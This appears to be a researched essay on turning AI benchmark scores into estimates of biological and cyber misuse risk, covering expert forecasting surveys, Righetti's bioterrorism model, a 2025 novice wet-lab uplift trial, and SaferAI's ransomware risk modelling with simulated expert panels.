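Because *r* can't be negative, *q* can't exceed 20%. If *q* was 10%, *r* was about 0.17%. This is only a rough check, because the medians of a group don't have to fit together in this way. By this reasoning, the 0.3% estimate was out of date as soon as o3 passed, and a consistent expert should have switched to 1.5%.

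TIME ran the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", as if the experts had already raised their estimates. But they had assessed a hypothetical model, not o3, and only human-caused epidemics, not pandemics in general. TIME also reported that the institute planned to ask the same experts again, to see whether their estimates had risen as they said they would.

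*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of a different panel, made up of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, who gave their forecasts after o3 had met the condition. The panel's median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results of a laboratory trial with novices. If these forecasters had known about the VCT result and thought it as important as the first panel did, their median should have been closer to 1.5%. The later question was, if anything, broader, because it also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage.

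They may not have known about the result, or they may have assumed that developers' safeguards would work. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the fivefold increase, but it is more practical than trying to tell the two figures apart by counting years without such an epidemic, which would take nearly two centuries.

### Disagreement and safeguards

The experts disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% (one in 20,000) or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The institute's chart of the first survey gives 95% confidence intervals for the medians. These indicate how precisely the survey estimates the group's median, and they can be narrow even when individual answers vary widely.

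These quartiles differ by a factor of 200, while the VCT result raised the first panel's median by a factor of five. A forecaster at the lower quartile who multiplied their estimate by five would reach 0.025%, still only a fortieth of the upper-quartile forecaster's initial estimate. Whether a developer should worry therefore depends much more on whose baseline it accepts than on whether its model passes the test. Test results can't resolve that disagreement, because it's mostly about how often people would try to cause such an epidemic, how often they would succeed, and how often they would cause one by accident.

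The experts also estimated how much a package of safeguards would reduce the 1.25% risk they gave if half of non-experts could synthesise influenza. Developers would have to keep the most capable models' weights private and protect the models against *jailbreaking* (tricks that get a model to answer forbidden requests). Major economies would also require companies that sell custom-made DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders. With all these measures in place, the median risk estimate fell to 0.4%, removing nearly nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline.

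These estimates are useful to policymakers because they separate the model's ability from the harm. By the experts' figures, a very capable model with strong safeguards is less dangerous than one with a much weaker result and no safeguards. But the 0.4% estimate is as hard to verify as the 1.5% one, and the experts had to assume that the safeguards would work reasonably well.

Only part of the package of safeguards is in place so far. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts after its limited release, compared with over 90% for the best-performing models. Some developers also release their models' weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a refusal or redirection rate of 88.9% on harmful requests for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, but anyone can download such a model and try to remove its safeguards. When TIME reported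 on the survey, the law did not require companies to screen DNA orders. The survey gives no estimate for partial safeguards, so even someone who trusts the experts must guess where the current risk lies between 0.4% and 1.5%.

### Righetti's model of the steps from ability to epidemic

The survey doesn't show how an expert got from a test score to 1.5%. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research organisation GovAI, gives a number for each step, which readers can dispute. His model covers "lone wolves", defined as individuals or groups of up to five not directed by a state or terrorist organisation. It counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, a tenth of the survey's threshold, so his estimates and the survey's describe different events.

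He also uses a different danger criterion. AI meets it if a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and if AI helps people produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. A model could get a perfect score on the VCT without meeting this criterion.

The model multiplies six parameters:

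*expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D*

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science degrees, and everyone else. These are his central values for the science graduates:

| Parameter | Before | With AI help | Evidence, in Righetti's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: people with the education and money | 20 million | 20 million | High |
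| *L*: share who could succeed in a laboratory | 1% | 11% | Low |
| *O*: share of those who would also succeed in real conditions | 33% | 33% | Medium |
| *R*: share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million | Low |
| *E*: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Low |
| *D*: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

(The report's summary table labels *O* as the share "caught or stopped", but the definition in the text and the formula both treat it as a success rate.)

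For *L*, Righetti considers how long people would keep trying. He assumes the number still trying roughly halves each time the duration doubles, so only about 8% of those who keep at it for a month would last a year. He bases this on past terrorist plots and answers from the institute's survey, and checks it against research on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. If most novices would give up within a few months, AI would have to help them quickly to make much difference.

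For science graduates, 20 million × 1% × 33% gives 66,000 people who could succeed before AI help. At 0.03 attempts per million people, they would make about 0.002 attempts a year. One in five attempts leads to an epidemic, so the annual risk from this group is about 0.04%. With AI help, the number of capable people rises to 726,000 and the attempt rate per million doubles, which raises the risk to about 0.87%.

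The same calculation for the other groups gives these annual risks:

| Group | Before | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 0.04% | 0.87% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.26% |
| Total | 0.17% | 1.38% |

Righetti's published figures, 0.15% and about 1.0%, differ from these totals because he ran simulations that drew each parameter from a range of possible values, then reported the middle result. When the ranges are lopsided and the model adds several groups together, that result generally differs from the product of the central values. The gap is wider for some other quantities. Multiplying the central values gives about 1.4 million people who could succeed with AI help, compared with 981,000 in his table. A 1.05% risk of 2.5 million deaths would mean 26,000 expected deaths a year, compared with his 14,000.

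The total also depends heavily on *R*. If AI raised laboratory success but left the rate of attempts unchanged, the total would reach only 0.81%. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from assuming that more graduates and other non-specialists would try. Righetti rates the evidence on this as low and notes that experts disagree, and a laboratory trial can't measure whether they would. The operational success rate stays the same in the summary table, even though the scenario includes AI help with planning.

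Righetti's 90% interval for the annual risk is wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% before AI help and from 0.15% to about 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. With AI help, their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, while Righetti's rose from 2,000 to 14,000. The abstract on GovAI's website gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion, so citations of the model are ambiguous unless they specify the version.

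Righetti values the additional 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion and suggests that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI defines severe harm by the damage an event would do, while his figure multiplies that damage by a small probability. The model predicts no deaths in most years and millions in a bad one. His calculation is reasonable for comparing the risk with the cost of safeguards, but it is a stricter test than OpenAI's wording requires.

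The survey suggests that AI could multiply the risk by five, and the model suggests about seven. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two studies were independent. Righetti co-authored the survey and used its answers as evidence for his parameters, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped him run the review. He also co-authored the later laboratory trial, which measured whether AI helps novices with practical work. That trial bears directly on *L*, the parameter that accounts for most of the remaining increase.

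## The 2025 laboratory trial and the forecasts made before it

Righetti had little evidence on how many novices could make a virus in a laboratory with help from AI. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial to measure something close to this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the main tasks. Most forecasters had expected a large difference.

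### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August, in 39 sessions of four hours each. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models included o3, which had matched the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test, and they ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

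Active Site gave the participants an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks modelled the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth (cell culture), assemble two rings of DNA (molecular cloning), and get cells to produce a harmless virus (virus production). The trial also included a warm-up task in measuring liquids and a final task in measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

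Active Site blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. The trial's comparison is therefore fairly close to the one in OpenAI's framework, which measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

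Hong and colleagues had expected many more completions when they planned the trial:

| | Internet alone: planned | Internet alone: actual | With AI: planned | With AI: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The forecasters were also wrong about where AI would help. They expected it to help most with cloning, where the AI group did slightly worse, and least with cell culture, where the AI group did 14 percentage points better. Cell culture relies on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. People who set danger criteria also have to guess which steps hold novices back.

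### What nine completions can rule out

There were only nine completions in total, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead, with a success rate of 7.8%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's success rate, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. The AI group's rate was 1.4 points lower than the control group's, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The 10-point increase in Righetti's danger criterion lies outside this interval, even though the virus in the trial was easier to make than influenza. This is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of his criterion, at least for novices with 156 hours.

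A smaller increase could still matter. This trial would probably not have detected a three-percentage-point increase in the success rate from AI, but among the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's model, that increase would give 600,000 more people the skills. They would still need a laboratory and supplies, which Active Site provided to the trial's participants. They would also have to combine the steps into one project, whereas the participants did them as separate exercises.

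### Signs of help along the way

The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues included all participants. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 80% with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). That result deserves some caution because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, and Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for testing several tasks.

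After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. The upper limit happens to match the one for the main outcome, but it refers to a single task, not the whole sequence. For the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarizes its best estimate for the average novice as about the same range.

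Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group. This count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over into later steps. An analysis that uses only the furthest step each person reached gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

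The exception was the last step of cloning. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People using the models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group did, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before anyone knew the results. Active Site had approached the institute only in August 2025, when the trial was already running. Parry and colleagues report these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

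| | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Chance is very unlikely to explain why the AI group's success rate fell so far below the forecasts. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been 0.4%. The overall forecast for the internet group is more consistent with the result, because at a true rate of 12% there is a 9% chance of five or fewer completions.

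Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates, and virologists were furthest away. But the virologists may have overestimated novices' ability more than AI's effect. Their medians imply that AI multiplies the completion rate by 1.33, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole panel. All three ratios are inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, and the virologists' ratio is almost the same as the later estimate of 1.32. The comparison is rough, since dividing one median by another doesn't give the median forecaster's view of the ratio, but it makes it harder to conclude that the virologists understood AI's effect least.

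The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant either. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group (p = 0.065). Parry and colleagues describe the order of the three groups as robust because it held in more than 75% of random resamples of the forecasters, but that leaves a fair chance that another panel would produce a different order.

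The forecasters overestimated the effects, and Hong and colleagues cite evidence that people who forecast social science experiments do so on average. Hong and colleagues had run pilots and consulted experts, but their planning figures were further from the results than the panel's medians.

### How the result changed beliefs about epidemics

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, so the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

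The 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, gave only slightly lower estimates of the risk. Their median started at 0.18% and moved to 0.10%. The difference between 0.3% and 0.18% is small compared with the 200-fold gap between the panel's quartiles. Choosing experts by their accuracy about laboratory work would therefore have done little to settle how likely an epidemic is.

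The panel also estimated the outbreak risk for different results of a hypothetical repeat trial in 2026. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded while the internet group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. These estimates lie almost on a straight line, and extending it to zero success gives a risk of about 0.2%. This suggests that the forecasters attributed most of the current risk to something other than novices with AI, which makes sense because the question also covered laboratory accidents.

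The answers fit less well with the panel's initial beliefs. In the first survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. Yet when the panel considered an imagined trial with 25% success, its median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. The imagined trial used newer models and had a less successful internet group, but the gap suggests that experts may raise their estimates more when asked to imagine an alarming result than when they simply expect one. If so, the earlier panel's increase from 0.3% to 1.5% for the virology test may also be too large.

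The median forecast for the repeat trial was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasters gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, but the result could easily fall outside that range by chance. If the true rate is 7% and the group again has 77 people, roughly nine trials out of ten would give a result between about 3% and 12%. The forecasters had seen the 2025 trial's result and one another's predictions, so they may have agreed partly because they started from the same numbers.

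### The same models in written tests

Novices gained much more from AI when the tasks required no laboratory equipment. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*) gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, as in the laboratory trial.

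AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the virologists' 22%. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the other three benchmarks with expert scores.

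AI did not improve the novices' scores on every benchmark. On a virus design task for which both groups received the key scientific paper, they scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues think the paper spared both groups a literature search, which is where AI might have helped most. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions. The evidence on the written questions comes from only ten people, who alternated between working with AI and without it.

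On most benchmarks, the best model working alone did better than the novices using AI. They often failed to get the models' best answers or to recognise a good one. This would matter more in a laboratory, where a wrong answer can waste a week's work.

Largely the same AI models gave novices a large advantage on a virology exam but little or none in completing laboratory tasks. For these novices and models, a high exam score was a poor sign of practical help. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write such exams in technical language and that trained users can spot bad advice that novices can't. The exam might therefore better predict how much AI helps working biologists, but nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial with them.

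The laboratory trial may also have underestimated how much the models could help a determined novice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could help a model find the problem. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

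One other hands-on trial provides weak evidence that AI helps. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time.

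The results after a second attempt are unclear. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more person in the internet group succeeded, which would bring the total to two, but they report three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to hide any advantage from AI. An earlier version, which used a model with vision and speech, went badly because the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing red buttons that the participants' equipment didn't have.

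Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy and recommended one that very few people can finish without AI. Active Site's trial used such a task, but hardly anyone finished it with AI either. A useful task must also be manageable with AI, and researchers can't know in advance whether it will be.

### Experts who misjudged their own speed

Forecasters may overestimate how much AI helps, and a trial with software developers suggests that people who have used it can too. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each task on their own projects, whether they could use AI. According to METR's summary, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut the time by 20%.

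These experts were judging work they had just done, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. In the laboratory trial, beliefs about the models also depended on whether people had used them. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lost confidence that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them. An AI developer that asks experts for their impression of a new model may therefore get a poor estimate of uplift.

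METR measured the slowdown with AI tools from early 2025, and began a larger experiment that August. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who returned from the original study (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by late 2025, and that the effect could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. Because of these gaps, METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an "unreliable signal".

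People's own estimates of how much AI helps them remain much higher than the experimental results. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work. METR suspects this was because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

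### Repeating the trial with newer models

The laboratory result could become outdated just as quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and scores on the virology test have risen since. In an article for METR (2026), Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting benchmark scores correctly. Developers could keep using benchmarks for individual releases, since they often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. He accepts that this approach would work only if a developer could tighten a model's safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

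The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with his estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models, so the panel's forecast of 7% can't yet be checked.

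## Turning cybersecurity benchmarks into risk estimates

Active Site measured what people could do with a model's help. For cyberattacks, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, have tried a cheaper approach. They describe to experts the hardest task a model can solve and ask how often criminals with that model would succeed. The answers provide a numerical estimate of how test scores translate into harm, which OpenAI's framework leaves to the judgement of its advisory group.

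### A two-hour workshop

The first attempt, in March 2025, was the pilot reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. It covered a single step of an attack, in which criminals who have used a targeted phishing email to get into a large company's systems have to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success at 25% without AI. The experts estimated how much an AI model would raise that chance, assuming the criminals could use all of the model's abilities.

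The researchers described those abilities using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from security competitions. Each puzzle has a *first solve time*, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with first solve times from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and asked the experts to treat each in turn as the hardest the model could solve.

Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven stayed to the end. They worked in two groups and followed the IDEA protocol at high speed. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to read a description and make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. Their final estimates average out as follows:

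| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. They concluded that the models of the time raised the criminals' chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

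The upper end of the curve is based on very few people's answers. For the three hardest puzzles, the published table has answers from only five of the seven experts, three in group A and two in group B. The researchers also excluded two experts' answers from their analysis because those experts had misunderstood the question.

Group A argued that a model that solves hard puzzles would help many criminal groups a lot, because their technical skills are limited. Group B argued that malware development involves many connected problems rather than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. If group B is right, Cybench is a poor indicator of how much a model would help criminals.

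The groups already disagreed on the second puzzle. Before discussing it, when they had discussed only one other puzzle, members of group A gave an average of 43% and members of group B 27%. The groups were too small to tell whether they started with different views or developed them through discussion. One member of group B later wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The two remaining members of that group gave identical final answers on the last three puzzles.

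Two members of group A lowered their estimates between the second puzzle and the third, although a model that can solve the third is assumed to be able to solve the second. One of them thought the third puzzle was more tedious than difficult. Both seem to have rated the puzzle instead of the model. Some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Others asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, none of which the question specified.

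The researchers concluded that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't help. They recommended tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies.

### From one step to yearly losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extends the approach to whole attacks. It models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each scenario has the four factors of a misuse model: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

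They then split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. An attacker has to succeed at every step in the scenario, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the previous ones.

For the baseline without AI, the researchers used case studies and figures from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. A security expert reviewed each scenario. To test whether such a review could catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one person and shows only that he could spot a figure that other specialists also considered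 wrong.

Next, the researchers tied each factor to one benchmark. They chose Cybench and BountyBench from two dozen candidates. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws taken from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers generally used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve breaking into working systems. Neither measures skills such as deceiving an employee, so some estimates depend on a test of a different skill. For example, the estimated size of the ransom in the ransomware scenario depends on which Cybench puzzle a model can solve.

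Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. The scenario had ten factors with five levels of ability each, so the IDEA protocol required every expert to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. It also required them to revise their estimates after an online workshop led by superforecasters. To limit the number of estimates, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

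### One factor worked through

The baseline for the ransomware scenario is ten actors, each making 200 attempts a year. The experts estimated how many actors there would be if a model could solve each of five increasingly difficult tasks. According to Lorenz and Fritz, who later reproduced the exercise with language models, the human panel's median for the hardest task was 30 actors after discussion. The median for attempts per actor at that task was 400 a year. Multiplying actors by attempts per actor gives 2,000 attempts a year without AI and 12,000 with it, a sixfold increase before any change in the success rate or the ransom.

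Murray and colleagues do not simply multiply medians. They turn each expert's answer into a probability distribution that matches the best guess and the stated range. For counts and dollar amounts, the distribution has a lower limit *a*, an upper limit *b* and a peak at the best guess *m*, and its mean is

*(a + 4m + b) / 6*

If an expert's best guess is 30 actors and the fitted limits are 15 and 105, the mean is 40. This is a third higher than the best guess because the range extends much further above that guess than below it.

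A computer then simulates the scenario many times. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Using one expert per run preserves links between that expert's estimates, since someone who expects many more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often.

The simulation produces a range of possible losses. For the human panel, the mean was above the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high estimates determines much of the headline figure. Yet the method probably also understates the risk from rare, extremely costly attacks. The experts gave ranges for average damage, and Murray and colleagues doubt that people can intuitively account for such extremes.

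The experts disagreed much more about counts and dollar amounts than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about counts and dollar amounts grew as the tasks became harder. Some answers look like errors. One expert's figure was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability.

The researchers also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they take the others' views seriously. The mean correlation between this distance and the width of the range was 0.38, but it was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another. Some experts apparently had little sense of when to be unsure, though the test compares them only with one another, and the whole group could be wrong.

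### Simulated experts

A human panel needs up to a month of part-time work to complete one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security specialists with different backgrounds.

On the ransomware scenario, these simulated experts gave probabilities that were within 6% of the human panel's on average. Their estimates of counts and dollar amounts were often lower than the panel's, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors, and in some cases the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

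This weakens the results for the scenarios without a human panel. In two of them, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of late 2025 appears to reduce the expected damage. One reason is that the simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another is that they often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the mean even when the best guess stays the same. For example, if the baseline is 30 actors with limits of 15 and 105, and a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 30 but narrows the limits to 25 and 35, the mean falls from 40 to 30 and the estimated risk drops by a quarter.

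Different language models can also give very different answers. Lorenz and Fritz ran the same ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz was also a co-author of the original.) These are the median estimates for a model that can solve the hardest task:

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
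| Attempts per year (product of the two) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's estimate is fairly close to the humans' estimate, while Claude Opus 4.1's estimate of the number of attempts is almost 19 times GPT-5.1's. The panels' written reasons don't explain the gap, since both include the same limits on criminal activity, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but come with different numbers.

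Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the March workshop with GPT-5.1. Its estimates differed from group A's by an average of five percentage points, compared with 16.6 points between the two human groups. But in earlier experiments, Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts resembled the more conservative humans. When human experts disagree, a simulated panel can match some of them whatever estimate it gives.

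Five simulated specialists also vary much less than five people. In the ransomware exercise, when one language model played different specialists, their answers differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after they saw a summary of each other's answers. When different models played the same specialist, the answers differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. Another model is therefore more useful for a second opinion than a new character description, which adds little.

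Feedback can make a simulated panel's estimates worse, as it did on one question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted an estimate of the average payment when attackers have AI help, but four of the five specialists in each simulated panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. In the Claude panel, the one specialist who had understood the question as intended gave $575,000 for the easiest task, then cut the estimate to $275,000 after seeing that the others were far lower.

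After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every specialist's initial estimate was near $550,000. They could easily repeat the exercise because a full run of the ransomware study cost only about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. Correcting an ambiguous question with human experts would mean asking them to do the work again.

### Checking the estimates

A simulated panel that matches a human one may share its mistakes, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested their panels on questions with known answers. They removed one AI system's score from the results of Cybench, BountyBench or CyberGym and asked the panel to estimate it from descriptions of the systems and the other systems' scores. CyberGym tests whether a system can trigger 1,507 known flaws in open-source software.

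Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Memorized scores don't seem to explain the models' accuracy, because their errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without supplying any other results.

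The panels did much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The true score fell within a specialist's plausible range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the missing system was better than all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate. A developer faces the same problem when testing its most capable model so far.

Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI systems were involved. With the names hidden, the correlation on Cybench and CyberGym was negative, and describing the benchmark made little difference. So the test mainly shows that language models can rank other models by strength when given their names. To estimate from a Cybench score how many more ransomware attacks will occur, a panel has to understand criminals and their victims, and the test doesn't measure that understanding.

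None of these studies compares its estimates with actual losses. Murray and colleagues say there is too little data on harm linked to AI. They value numerical estimates because later damage can show them to be wrong, but they call their own results illustrative and ask readers not to treat them as forecasts of risk in the coming years. That caution is fair for a new method, but it means later losses can't count as evidence for or against their estimates.

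A sixfold rise in ransomware attempts should be noticeable even in the available data, which are poor because attackers rarely reveal their failures and companies often hide attacks. But the absence of such a rise wouldn't show that the experts had overestimated what a Cybench score implies, because their estimates assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond with new measures.

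To get a forecast they can check against what happens, researchers would have to ask experts for something like the number of ransomware attacks a named agency will report in a given year. The experts would take into account the safeguards and defenders they expect. Forecasts of reported cybercrime losses take this form. The experts could also give a second forecast that assumes models reach a particular score, as in the virology survey.

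### When models reach the top of the benchmark

Murray and colleagues use only benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum. Cybench soon stopped meeting this condition. The results that Lorenz and Fritz collected in March 2026 show how quickly scores rose:

| Model | Share of Cybench solved |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% |

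The December study's "state of the art" level, set in October 2025, corresponded to solving 55% of the puzzles and was out of date within about five months.

Once a model solves every task in a benchmark, the risk estimate can't rise any further. A later model that is far better at attacking real networks gets the same estimate as the first one to finish the benchmark. The estimate can also be too high if the model saw the puzzles during training. Researchers can switch to a harder benchmark such as CyberGym, but they then need new expert estimates, because the old ones don't link CyberGym scores to ransomware risk.

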